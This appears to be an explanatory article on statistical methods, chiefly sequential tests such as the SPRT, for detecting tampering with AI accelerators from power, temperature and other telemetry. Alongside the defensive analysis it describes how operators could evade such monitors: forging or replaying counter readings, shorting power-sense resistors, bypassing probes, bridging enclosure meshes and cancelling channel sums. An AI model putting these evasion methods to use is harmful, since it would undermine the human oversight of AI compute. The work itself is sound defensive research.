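# Sequential change detection for finding tampering with AI chips from weak telemetry evidence

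## The problem: weak readings, rare tampering and false alarms

Sequential change detection is a branch of statistics for detecting, as observations arrive, that the process producing them has changed. Engineers have long used it to catch machines drifting out of adjustment. A possible newer use is detecting tampering with AI accelerators, the chips (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. An accelerator produces a steady stream of readings, such as power draw and temperature, but tampering may change them so little that no single reading would justify an alarm. A sequential test adds up the evidence from many readings and raises an alarm only when the total is too large to attribute to chance.

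### Who would monitor accelerators, and why

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual case for governing AI through its hardware. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects, a few companies dominate production of the advanced ones, and training a leading model takes very large numbers of them. A government could therefore ask for mechanisms in or around the chip that report its location, count its computation, or stop it when a licence expires. Any such mechanism gives the chip's owner a reason to defeat it. Most chip security protects users against outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that here the user may be the attacker, with physical access to the hardware and perhaps a large commercial or military advantage to gain.

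A national regulator might do the monitoring under domestic law, or an inspectorate might do it under a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers both settings and takes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' nuclear material, as the nearest model for the treaty case. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) distinguishes a cloud provider's tenant, who rents GPU time and controls only the programs running there, from a hardware operator, who runs the machines and controls all of their software. A provider can rely on its own instruments to monitor a tenant, but an outside verifier monitoring an operator cannot, and the operator also has physical access to the chip.

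The protection needed depends on the attacker. Ansari expects commercial firms to attack mostly through software, by modifying firmware or exploiting flaws in licence checks. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits with a focused ion beam, but each chip must be edited separately, so doing this to thousands would be economically implausible. Ansari concludes that the right standard is evidence, meaning that an attack should leave traces that somebody can later find. A statistical monitor could help meet that standard, but it would be much less useful against an attacker who does not mind being discovered, because an alarm cannot stop an attack by itself.

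### Altered chips, false readings and undeclared work

Telemetry means readings taken repeatedly from a chip or its surroundings. Software reads some from counters on the chip. Others come from devices outside it, such as a current probe around a power cable or a sensor in an enclosure wall. A verifier may hope to find three different things in these readings.

One kind of tampering is physical alteration of the chip or its enclosure. An operator might open the casing to disable a metering circuit or steal a secret. For example, schemes that check a chip's location depend on cryptographic keys stored on the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that someone with physical access may be able to extract these keys and use them to impersonate the chip from somewhere else. Alterations can leave an electrical trace, because changing logic gates or wiring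 inside a chip changes its capacitance, and therefore the impedance of the network that supplies its power. *ChipletQuake* (2025), which senses this impedance from within the chip, reports that the effect depends on the size, location and nature of the tampering. A careful attacker will therefore choose an alteration with a small effect, which leaves the verifier with weak readings.

Falsified readings are also tampering, but they pose a different problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) observe in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that software under the operator's control reads the on-chip counters. The operator could invent the values, or replay a recording of permitted work while running something else. Accumulating readings does not help against a good replay, because the total also looks normal. If the operator instead subtracts a few watts from each true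 reading, this leaves a constant shift, which a sum can detect if the verifier has an honest baseline. The remedy has to come from the measuring equipment. Rahman and Tajdari's results are conditional on hardware that prevents operators from forging counter values, signs the readings on their way to the verifier, and attests the monitoring software. Gargiulo and Kulp instead put a probe owned by the verifier on the GPU's power supply, which requires physical access and probably a continuous presence on site.

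Undeclared work is a separate violation from tampering. An operator may train a model on hardware declared for inference (running a finished model) while leaving the chip and its sensors intact. Tampering is often a means to undeclared work, so the literature tends to treat the two together, but a monitor that detects one has not necessarily detected the other. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compared a GPU's current with recordings of the declared work and found that the check responded to both undeclared training and harmless non-AI computation. Kimpson likens such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which the verifier must investigate but for which the operator may have an innocent explanation.

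### Baselines, errors and alarms

A monitor compares each reading with a baseline, which is the record of a chip's normal behaviour. The residual is the reading minus the value the baseline predicts, divided by the normal standard deviation σ. If the baseline predicts 500 watts for some task, with a σ of 10 watts, then a reading of 507 watts has a residual of 0.7. On an untouched chip, the residuals scatter around zero, nearly all between −2 and 2.

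Some of that scatter is random error, which varies between readings and so averages out. The sum of n independent residuals has a standard deviation of only √n, because highs and lows largely cancel. Systematic error stays the same across readings, so averaging doesn't remove it. For example, a probe may read one watt high all year, or the verifier may have recorded the baseline in a cooler room.

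A monitor can raise an alarm on a chip that nobody has touched, which is a false alarm, or raise no alarm when a chip has been tampered with, which is a missed detection. For a monitor that runs continuously, the detection delay, the time from the start of a change to the alarm, is often a more useful measure, because tampering found after a year has usually served its purpose. Raising the alarm limit makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay.

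Suppose an alteration raises a chip's average power by 5 watts, half a standard deviation. Readings from the altered and untouched chips then overlap so much that someone guessing from a single reading which chip it came from will be wrong four times in ten. Adding up 400 residuals makes the chips much easier to tell apart. The total centres on 0 for the untouched chip and 200 for the altered one, with a standard deviation of 20 for both. These centres are ten standard deviations apart, so a limit at 100 gives about three errors in ten million for either chip. At one reading a second, collecting the 400 takes less than seven minutes.

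The gain from adding up readings is larger still across a fleet. Suppose 10,000 accelerators each give one reading a second, and the verifier tolerates about one false alarm a day from all of them combined. If the verifier judges each reading by itself, the limit has to be six standard deviations, and the altered chip would cross it about once in twenty months. If the verifier instead adds up each chip's readings in blocks of 400 and sets the limit at 100, it gets slightly fewer false alarms and catches the altered chip within 15 minutes.

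These figures assume independent, bell-shaped residuals and a perfect baseline. The main concern is the baseline. If it is wrong by a tenth of σ on every chip, which is one watt in this example, each block total moves up by 40. The limit is then three standard deviations away instead of five, and false alarms rise from less than one a day to about 2,900 a day. Tampering that shifts the average by a tenth of σ would have the same effect on the totals, so the verifier cannot distinguish persistent tampering from a persistent baseline error using the sums alone, however long it waits.

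Chips also change for reasons other than tampering. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) collects reports from large computing clusters where temperature alone shifts the speed of work by 1–2% over a day, and overheating GPUs, congested network links and similar faults cut it by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. These benign faults are real changes, so a sensitive monitor will react to them, and finding the cause takes other evidence.

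If one chip in a group of ten thousand has been tampered with, and a monitor wrongly flags one in a hundred untouched chips each month, a month's alarms will include about a hundred untouched chips and at most one that was tampered with. Inspectors who open a hundred enclosures and find nothing will soon stop trusting the alarms, and the operator loses working time with each inspection.

### How far the field has got

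Accelerators with built-in protection against tampering are still proposals. The most developed is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a sealed enclosure holding the AI chip and a second, auditable processor that can monitor what passes in and out. If somebody breaches the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys the chip uses to sign its reports. Optionally, the circuit can also blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

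In the companion report *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) distinguish tamper-evident enclosures, which only show an inspector that someone has opened them, from tamper-responsive enclosures, which sense the breach and react on their own. They consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use, provided that nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. Promises about future use need the automatic reaction, since otherwise an operator could openly break the seal and keep using the device. Tamper-evident enclosures would probably be simpler and quicker to build, because they need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. Simple versions could use seals and round-the-clock cameras, as nuclear monitoring does.

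Manufacturers have enclosed cryptographic processors in this way for decades, on a smaller scale. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that four such devices on the market held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American certification standard. An AI accelerator is harder to seal because up to 1,200 watts of heat must leave through the security boundary. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can likely compromise the best enclosures available, though they find the cost per device of doing so hard to estimate. O'Gara and colleagues noted that nobody had yet tested the existing techniques extensively on high-performance AI chips.

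Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false positives among their design goals, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alerts that are rare for any one chip can still disrupt a cluster of thousands. Where a design responds to a breach by destroying the accelerator, a false alarm destroys one that nobody tampered with, so a weak statistical signal is better suited to calling an inspector than to triggering fuses.

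Trustworthy telemetry is no further along. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) observes that current GPUs expose little telemetry that a verifier can trust, and that a resourceful adversary can modify or virtualise the GPUs. It proposes inferring activity from the timing and memory behaviour of computations. Ansari classes both flexHEG-style verification and attestation strong enough to withstand a state with physical access as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari also cites an estimate that metering built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and a further four years before enough chips in use would have it.

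Most experiments have looked for undeclared work. Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp, trained classifiers to recognise hidden training in short stretches of telemetry. Kimpson moved towards accumulating evidence by requiring several suspicious stretches close together before an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues went furthest, with a sequential test that multiplies together the evidence from successive five-minute windows of a datacentre's power draw, but they used simulated power data and were again looking for hidden training. Tee and Happel showed in small-scale tests that they could re-identify individual GPUs by their fingerprints. That may help to expose a substituted chip, but monitoring a chip for gradual change is a different task. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have applied a sequential test to physical tampering with an accelerator.

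It is still an open question whether a verifier can keep false alarms rare across thousands of chips and still catch tampering that builds up slowly, or that stays so constant that it looks like an error in the baseline. Much of the available evidence comes from work on the same problem in other fields, especially nuclear accountancy and industrial process monitoring.

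## Turning chip telemetry into scores that can be added

In a sequential test, the verifier adds up one score per reading. The score must account for the chip's workload, because a GPU's power draw can change by hundreds of watts when a new job starts, and a total of raw readings would mostly reflect how hard the chip had been working. The score must also rise when a reading favours tampering and fall when it favours normal operation.

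### What the verifier can measure

Recent NVIDIA GPUs supply nine basic readings through NVML, the manufacturer's management library. These are processor utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, the processor and memory clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction over PCIe, the link to the host computer. Rahman and Tajdari collected all nine once a second without measurably slowing the GPU's work. Tampering could change several of these readings. Added circuitry draws power and gives off heat, a device spliced into the PCIe link may slow its traffic, and a change to the voltage supply can alter the clock speed. However, anyone with administrator rights on the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*.

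Signing the readings inside the chip would stop that kind of forgery but wouldn't protect the sensor. For *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), Yang, Adámek and Armour took several GPUs apart and found that most calculate current from the voltage across a resistor in the supply line. Overclockers short this resistor, which makes the card under-read its power and lets it draw more than its limit. An operator could hide extra power draw in the same way, and the firmware would sign a wrong figure.

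Power sensors can be inaccurate even when nobody has tampered with them. Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 GPUs and found errors of up to 5% in either direction, whereas NVIDIA's documentation specifies 5 watts. On a chip drawing 700 watts, a 5% error is 35 watts. If the error on each card stays constant, comparing readings with a baseline recorded on that card cancels it out. A harder problem is that the sensors on A100 and H100 GPUs measure power during only a quarter of the running time. For one short program, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which part of the program the sensor measured.

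A probe on the power cable avoids most of these problems. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an open-source probe, reports that slow and averaged on-board readings have forced researchers to lengthen their test programs by several orders of magnitude to collect enough samples. Probes also have errors. The one Yang and colleagues used took 5,000 samples a second, but its rated current error amounts to 6 watts on a 12-volt line, and it did not measure a supply rail that can carry another 10 watts. Petrie and Aarne consider power hard to falsify without physical changes. One such change might be running a second cable around the probe.

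The difference between the probe and the on-board reading is also worth monitoring. Both follow the workload, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the workload's effect and makes a shorted resistor or a forged counter stand out. Rahman and Tajdari made a simple comparison of this sort between a desktop GPU's reported power and a smart plug's readings for 49 workloads.

Timing challenges measure how quickly a chip completes a task, so they don't rely on its sensors. Monfared and colleagues propose that a verifier send the GPU a task containing a fresh random number and time the answer. Hash puzzles load the parallel cores, matrix multiplications load the tensor cores that do most AI arithmetic, and chains of squarings, which can't be run in parallel, test sequential speed. A further test checks whether data is stored in the GPU's own memory. The verifier averages the response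 times over many rounds and compares the result with a limit. Slow answers could reveal a substituted chip, a lowered clock or undeclared work competing for the hardware, but the challenges would miss any alteration that leaves speed unchanged. The operator cannot make the GPU answer faster than its hardware allows, but might pass the task to a faster machine and delay the answer until the expected time. The puzzles also use considerable power, which limits how often the verifier can send them.

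Enclosure sensors respond most directly to physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne describe designs that measure the capacitance of a conductor wound around the enclosure, the resistance of a wire mesh in its walls, or the way radio waves travel inside it. They note that the radio method had been tested only with metallic probes. The *ChipletQuake* design has circuits that disturb the power supply by switching on and off at chosen frequencies, while nearby sensors record the resulting voltage. The verifier picks the circuits, sensors and frequencies at random each time, so an attacker cannot replay old readings. Its designers built it on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the user can rewire, but in a GPU the manufacturer would have to include the circuits. To forge either kind of reading, an attacker would have to reach the sensor's wiring without disturbing it, for example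 by bridging a mesh with wire of the same resistance.

### From a reading to a score

The verifier starts by predicting what the reading should be. A simple model for power is a weighted sum:

predicted power = a + b × utilisation + c × clock speed + d × air temperature

The verifier fits the weights a to d to the baseline. Yang and colleagues cite several published models that predict GPU power from performance counters, some linear and some built from many decision trees. The temperature of the incoming air is a safer input than the chip's own temperature, because an alteration that draws extra power also warms the chip, and a model that uses chip temperature then predicts part of the extra power as normal. Utilisation and clock speed come from counters that the operator may be able to forge, which would distort the residual even if the power probe is trustworthy.

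Other chips can serve as the baseline instead of a model. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied failing GPUs in a ByteDance cluster. It compared each GPU with the others in its server that were running the same task at the same moment, in groups of up to eight. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies the idea across 60 servers training a single model. A change in workload affects the whole group, so it cancels out in the comparison, and nobody has to declare what the work is. But the comparison can't reveal tampering if an operator alters every chip in the group in the same way.

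Subtracting the prediction from the reading and dividing by σ gives the residual, x. The value of σ should match the chip's current activity. If power normally scatters by 10 watts under load and 2 watts at idle, a 5-watt shift is 0.5σ under load and 2.5σ at idle. A monitor that used 10 watts throughout would score the idle shift at only 0.5σ, understating the stronger evidence. Some counters barely scatter. Lablup's GPUs stayed above 99% utilisation during stable training, and residuals from a counter that close to its maximum won't follow a bell curve.

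Readings also go missing, and in the ByteDance cluster some counters disappeared for days. Sun and colleagues filled gaps by linear interpolation and gave their model the amount of missing data as an input. In a running sum, interpolated readings would count the evidence from neighbouring readings twice. It is better to add nothing to the sum for a gap, and to monitor the number of gaps separately because an operator can cause them.

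Successive residuals usually resemble each other, because a chip takes time to warm or cool and a job's phases last longer than a second. This resemblance is called autocorrelation. It means that each reading contains less new information than it appears to, and ignoring it makes false alarms far more frequent than the threshold implies. Suppose each residual carries over a fraction φ of the previous one, plus fresh noise. The verifier can estimate φ from the baseline and keep only the new part:

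new residual = (xₜ − φxₜ₋₁) / √(1 − φ²)

On an untouched chip these new residuals are independent and have a standard deviation of one again. But the subtraction also removes much of a lasting shift. With φ = 0.9, a shift of δ leaves only 0.23δ in each new residual, and detection takes 19 times as many readings. Detecting the 5-watt alteration, which took 400 readings and under seven minutes before, now takes 7,600 readings and just over two hours. The loss comes from the correlation rather than the method, since 19 correlated readings hold only about as much information about a lasting shift as one independent reading. A sudden shift leaves a larger trace at first, moving the new residual by 2.3δ in the reading where the shift begins. If the correlation fades within seconds, averaging over blocks of a minute or so also works, though it is a cruder remedy.

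The last step turns the residual into a log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how much more probable the reading is under tampering than under normal operation. On an untouched chip, the probability of a residual x is proportional to exp(−x²/2), the standard bell curve. If tampering raises the average by δ, the curve moves along by δ and the probability becomes proportional to exp(−(x − δ)²/2). Dividing the tampered value by the normal value and taking the logarithm gives

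score = x²/2 − (x − δ)²/2 = δx − δ²/2

Probabilities of independent readings multiply, so their logarithms add, and the running total of the scores is the log-likelihood ratio for all the readings together. For example, if δ = 0.5 and a reading is 507 watts where the baseline predicts 500, so that x = 0.7, the score is 0.35 − 0.125 = 0.225. The reading is therefore 1.25 times as probable on an altered chip as on an untouched one. Any residual below 0.25 scores negative. The average score is −0.125 on an untouched chip and +0.125 on an altered one, so the total drifts down in normal operation and up under tampering.

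The analyst must choose δ before knowing the true shift. If the true shift is less than half of δ, the average score stays negative and the total does not trend upward. The score also detects only rises in power, so detecting a fall requires a second running total with −δ in place of δ. A single glitch with a residual of 20 scores 9.9, as much as 79 average readings from the altered chip, so it makes sense to cap residuals at about ±3 before scoring them.

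### When no model of tampering exists

For most kinds of tampering, nobody knows δ or even which readings would change. There also appears to be no large collection of physically altered accelerators to learn from. *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters* (Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia, 2025) proposes putting special counters and a small machine-learning model inside the accelerator. Rahaman and colleagues could train their model because they could generate as many attacks as they liked by altering images to fool an image classifier.

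The alternative is an anomaly score, which measures only how unlike the baseline a reading is. It might be the squared residual, or the distance to the most similar readings in the baseline. Such scores have arbitrary scales, so the verifier has to convert them before adding them up. One method is the conformal p-value, which ranks the new reading's anomaly score among those of n baseline readings:

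p = (1 + number of baseline scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If the new reading comes from the same process as the baseline, its p-value falls below 0.01 at most 1% of the time, whatever the noise distribution and whichever anomaly score the verifier chose. This guarantee requires every ordering of the readings to be equally likely, so it does not hold when readings are autocorrelated or drift slowly. The size of the baseline also limits how much evidence one reading can provide. With 9,999 baseline readings, for example, the p-value cannot go below 1 in 10,000.

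The verifier can turn each p-value into a score that can be added by taking the logarithm of a function such as 1/(2√p). This function's average is at most one when nothing is wrong, which makes it an e-value. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5 and a score of 1.6, while a p-value of 1 gives a score of −0.7. On an untouched chip the total drifts downwards, as it does with log-likelihood ratios. However, p-values that come from the same stored baseline all share its errors.

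A verifier that doesn't know what change to look for can need many more readings to detect it. Squaring each residual treats rises and falls alike, but for a shift of 0.5σ the sum of squares needs about eight times as many readings as the sum of the residuals. The verifier can avoid most of this increase by adding up signed residuals over a block of readings and then squaring the total. Small shifts accumulate before the squaring, so checking for both rises and falls requires very few extra readings.

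### Combining channels

Tampering may leave a small trace in several channels. Suppose all nine NVML channels shift by 0.2σ and their noise is independent. The sum of the nine residuals shifts by 1.8σ and has a standard deviation of √9σ = 3σ, so the nine channels together act like one channel shifted by 0.6σ. The number of samples needed from each channel is inversely proportional to the square of this shift, so detection is nine times as fast as with one channel.

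The nine channels are far from independent, because a busier chip draws more power, runs hotter and moves more data. If the correlation between every pair of residuals is 0.5, the variance of the sum grows from 9 to 45, its standard deviation is 6.7, and the equivalent shift drops to about 0.27σ. Detection then takes five times as long as with independent channels.

Correlation helps, however, when tampering moves only one channel. The other eight channels then predict part of its noise, and subtracting that prediction makes a 0.2σ shift as easy to detect as a 0.27σ shift would be without it. The log-likelihood ratio covers both cases. For residuals **x**, expected shifts **d** and correlation matrix C, the score is **d**ᵀC⁻¹**x** − **d**ᵀC⁻¹**d**/2. When channels are nearly copies of each other, small errors in C produce extreme weights, so merging those channels first is safer.

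If the verifier doesn't know the pattern of shifts, it needs a rule for combining channels. It can sum the nine running totals, take the largest, or hold a vote that requires, say, five of the nine to exceed their own limits. The table shows how many readings each rule needs for a 90% chance of catching the tampering, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on an untouched chip. The figures are for independent channels and a forger who reports whatever value does the most damage.

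| Rule | All nine shift by 0.2σ | All nine shift by 0.2σ, one forged | Only one shifts, by 0.6σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 53 | never | 478 |
| Largest | 216 | 228 | 69 |
| Vote (five of nine) | 80 | 98 | almost never |

Summing works best when tampering leaves a faint trace across many channels, but one forged channel can defeat it. A forged channel whose residuals average −1.6 cancels the other eight. Such a channel would look very odd by itself, which is a reason to test each channel separately as well. Taking the largest total suits a change confined to one channel, and forging a channel cannot hide what the others show, although a single faulty channel can set off any number of false alarms. Voting tolerates one channel forged in either direction but rarely detects tampering that moves only one channel. Running the sum and the largest total side by side, each with half the false-alarm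 allowance, requires only five more readings for each method, 58 instead of 53 for the sum and 74 instead of 69 for the largest total.

The rules for combining channels protect against forgery only when the channels come from sources that an attacker must defeat separately, such as the counters, a probe on the cable and a sensor in the enclosure. All nine NVML readings reach the verifier through one driver, so an operator who controls the driver can falsify all of them.

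Cluster operators tend to combine signals by some form of voting. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that flags a server only when several indicators differ from those of its peers over consecutive time windows. It wrongly flagged 12.4% of healthy servers in a test sample and missed 7.8% of degraded ones. Lablup had reason not to rely on any one signal, because its engineers searched 751 metrics around ten GPU failures and found none that stood out consistently, even when the same fault recurred on the same server.

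Sun and colleagues instead warn only when at least N of the latest K scores exceed a threshold. For one type of memory fault, dropping this requirement raised the share of faults caught from 42% to 69% but lowered the share of warnings that were correct from 61% to 29%. Counting threshold crossings filters out isolated spikes, but it also discards how far each score lies from the threshold. As a result, detecting a small, steady shift in normally distributed noise takes at least 57% more readings with a count than with a sum.

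### Benign changes and how often they happen

Many benign changes in telemetry are far larger than the effects of the tampering a verifier hopes to catch. Heat is the most common cause. Liu and colleagues describe one GPU running at 1.93 GHz at 50°C while another, at 77°C, had slowed to 1.38 GHz. Some of these differences are permanent. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) reports that the GPUs at the rear of a server consistently run hotter than those at the front and slow down more often, and *Lit Silicon* (2025) finds that the hotter GPUs in a server hold back the cooler ones. Chips in the same server therefore need their own baselines even when the verifier compares them with each other.

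Each job also warms a chip at the start and lets it cool at the end. A hotter chip leaks more current and draws more power for the same work, so the residuals will follow this thermal cycle unless the model includes it. Ageing acts more slowly, as dust builds up, fans wear out and components degrade. It can produce the same gradual drift that a verifier would expect from someone tampering slowly.

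Slow-running chips are hard to identify because they often pass ordinary health checks. Liu and colleagues found servers that drew 10–15% less power than the cluster average and computed more slowly, although their utilisation and clock speeds looked normal. For a chip that should draw 500 watts, that is a drop of 50 to 75 watts, at least ten times the 5-watt alteration used as an example here. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of large training jobs encountered such slowdowns.

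Software can change the readings even when the chip stays the same. In spring 2023, a driver update let users of NVIDIA GPUs choose between averaged and instantaneous power readings. Any monitor that switched between them would have recorded a change in scatter across the whole fleet on the same day. A change on every chip at once suggests a software cause, and the verifier can ask for notice of updates.

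Memory faults build up over time. When part of a GPU's memory fails, the chip replaces the bad row with a spare and counts the replacement. One of Lablup's GPUs replaced 254 rows in 55 days, most of them within about a week, without reporting any error codes. The host computer later stopped recognising the GPU, and the operators replaced it. Fault rates from older chips are a poor guide to newer ones. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that GPU memory in the Delta supercomputer was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware from 2022 to 2024. But *Leto* (2026) cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*,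 report that memory had become the leading cause of interruptions in a recurring Meta training job, causing 23% of them.

Data from three large fleets and one projection give a rough overall rate. The sources count slightly different things, and some of the interruptions they count came from software or the network.

| Fleet | Reported by | What happened | Per 1,000 GPUs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
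| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Salpekar and colleagues | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 0.3, assuming eight GPUs per server |
| Meta's Llama 3 training, up to 16,384 GPUs | Lablup | 419 interruptions in 54 days | 0.5 |
| South Korean training cluster, 504 GPUs | Lablup | 17 failures in 55 days | 0.6 |
| Meta, projected to 100,000 GPUs | Salpekar and colleagues | one failure every 18 minutes | 0.8 |

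At these rates, a fleet of 10,000 accelerators would have three to eight faults a day, several times the allowance of one false alarm a day. Raising the statistical threshold would not prevent the alarms they cause, because the change in the chip or its surroundings is real. A monitor that looks for one well-understood fault can produce few alarms. Sun and colleagues ran one for a month on more than 10,000 GPUs and got 50 alerts, 40 of which engineers confirmed as genuine faults. A verifier looking for tampering would count those 40 as false alarms.

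Some faults are also hard to confirm afterwards. *Leto* cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes cleared 73% of failures, so an inspector who arrived later might find the chip behaving normally. At Meta, tracing numerical errors to particular servers took several hours to several days. Error codes explain some faults immediately, but at Lablup they identified only 10 of 21 server failures. If that share held across 10,000 accelerators, error codes would leave up to about four faults a day unexplained.

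## The sequential probability ratio test: deciding about one suspect chip

When an unexplained fault makes a chip suspect, the verifier must decide whether its readings show the shift that tampering would cause. The verifier could collect a fixed number of new readings and compare their total with a limit. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) usually reaches a decision sooner, because the verifier checks the total after every reading and stops once the evidence for or against tampering is strong enough.

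The test came out of weapons trials in the Second World War. As Milton Friedman later recalled, the standard statistical advice to the US Navy was to compare two shell designs by firing a set number of rounds, such as 1,000. A navy captain, Garret Schuyler, objected that an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred that one design was better. Friedman and Allen Wallis worked in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, whose wartime work is the subject of Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020). They could not solve the problem and took it to a colleague, Abraham Wald. Some sampling schemes already called for a second sample when the first was inconclusive, as the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* explains. Wald's test, published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), could stop after any observation.

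### How the test works

The verifier first chooses two error rates: α, the acceptable chance of a false alarm, and β, the acceptable chance of a missed detection. After each reading, the verifier adds the log-likelihood ratio, δx − δ²/2, to a running total that starts at zero. There are then three possibilities:

- if the total is at or above ln((1 − β)/α), the verifier stops and flags the chip;
- if it is at or below ln(β/(1 − α)), the verifier stops and clears the chip;
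- otherwise the verifier takes another reading.

Take the alteration that adds 5 watts, or 0.5σ, with α = 0.001 and β = 0.01. The upper limit is ln 990, or about 6.9, and the lower limit is about −4.6. Suppose the first three residuals are 0.7, 1.2 and −0.2. Their scores add up to 0.475, so these readings are 1.6 times as probable on an altered chip as on an untouched one. Flagging the chip requires a ratio of 990. The total is still between the two limits, so the verifier takes another reading.

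The limits control the error rates by bounding them. If the likelihood ratio at the upper limit is B, any sequence of readings that ends at or past that limit is at least B times as probable on an altered chip as on an untouched one. Summed over all such sequences, the chance of flagging an altered chip, 1 − β, is at least B times the chance of flagging an untouched one, α, so α is at most (1 − β)/B. The same argument at the lower limit, where the ratio is A, shows that β is at most A(1 − α). Treating both inequalities as equalities and solving for A and B gives Wald's limits. The argument does not require independent readings (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Sequential probability ratio test*), although the likelihood ratio for the whole sequence is harder to calculate without independence.

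The limits are approximate because the total rarely lands exactly on a limit. In this example it overshoots by about 0.3 on average. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's limits guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β, so one of them could slightly exceed its target. Limits of ln(1/α) and ln β guarantee both rates. Here those limits are 6.91 and −4.61. There is little reason not to use them, since they lengthen the test by less than a tenth of a reading.

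Overshoot also makes the test stricter than the verifier asked for. In the example, the actual error rates are about 0.00075 and 0.0075, and the test takes two or three extra readings to reach them. Fischer and Ramdas save some of these readings by adding as much to each score as the guarantee on false alarms allows.

### How many readings it needs

The average length of the test follows from Wald's identity, by which the average final total equals the average number of readings multiplied by the average score per reading. On an altered chip, the total ends near 6.9 in 99% of tests and near −4.6 in the other 1%, so the average final total is 6.78. Each reading adds 0.125 on average, so the test takes about 54 readings. On an untouched chip, the final total averages −4.59 and each reading subtracts 0.125 on average, so the test takes about 37 readings.

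A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs (3.09 + 2.33)²/0.5², or about 117 readings. The standard bell curve has one thousandth of its area above 3.09 and one hundredth above 2.33. The SPRT therefore needs 54% fewer readings on an altered chip and 69% fewer on an untouched one. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes savings of 50% or more as common.

At one reading a second, the verifier would decide in under a minute on average. Autocorrelation as strong as in the earlier example would raise that average to about 17 minutes for an altered chip and 12 minutes for an untouched one.

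Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. Flagging a shift of 0.1σ would take about 1,360 independent readings, even with a test designed for a shift of that size. Engineers often look for much larger changes. *Fault Detection and Isolation Based on Structural Analysis* applies the SPRT to a simulated cluster of engines and sets it to detect a shift of 1.8σ, which would take only four or five readings with the limits used in this section.

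In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that among all tests with error rates no higher than those of a given SPRT, the SPRT needs the fewest readings on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The MIT course notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) call this result unexpectedly strong because it means that accepting longer tests on altered chips would not allow shorter ones on untouched chips.

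The theorem requires the readings to be independent and to all come from the same distribution, which must be exactly one of the two the verifier specified, here a shift of zero or of 0.5σ. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes a result of Tze Leung Lai showing that the SPRT can still come close to the optimum when readings depend on each other, if both error rates are very small. The theorem also covers only the average number of readings, and about one test in twenty on an altered chip would run past the 117 readings of the fixed-size test.

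### When the true shift lies between the two hypotheses

An operator has no reason to choose an alteration of exactly 0.5σ. The table uses Wald's formulas, ignoring overshoot, to show how the example test behaves for other shifts.

| True shift | Chance of flagging the chip | Average number of readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 37 |
| 0.1σ | 1.5% | 59 |
| 0.25σ | 40% | 127 |
| 0.4σ | 94% | 82 |
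| 0.5σ | 99% | 54 |
| 1σ | almost 100% | 18 |

The test still works when the shift is larger than expected. A chip with a shift of only 0.1σ nearly always passes, so a cleared chip probably has no shift near 0.5σ but may still have a smaller one. The same row applies to an untouched chip whose baseline is 0.1σ too low. The verifier would flag such a chip 15 times as often as intended.

The worst case is a shift near 0.25σ, where the average score is zero and the total wanders between the limits with no tendency to reach either. The test then takes longer on average than the fixed-size test, and its verdict is little better than chance. At 0.25σ, about one test in ten would still be running after 300 readings. Fauß and Poor (2020) warn in *Fading Boundaries* that some sequential tests run far beyond the average in this situation. The fixed-size test cannot give a meaningful verdict on such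 a chip either, but it ends after a set number of readings. This matters because such a shift might come from a failing sensor, which the verifier would need to know about quickly.

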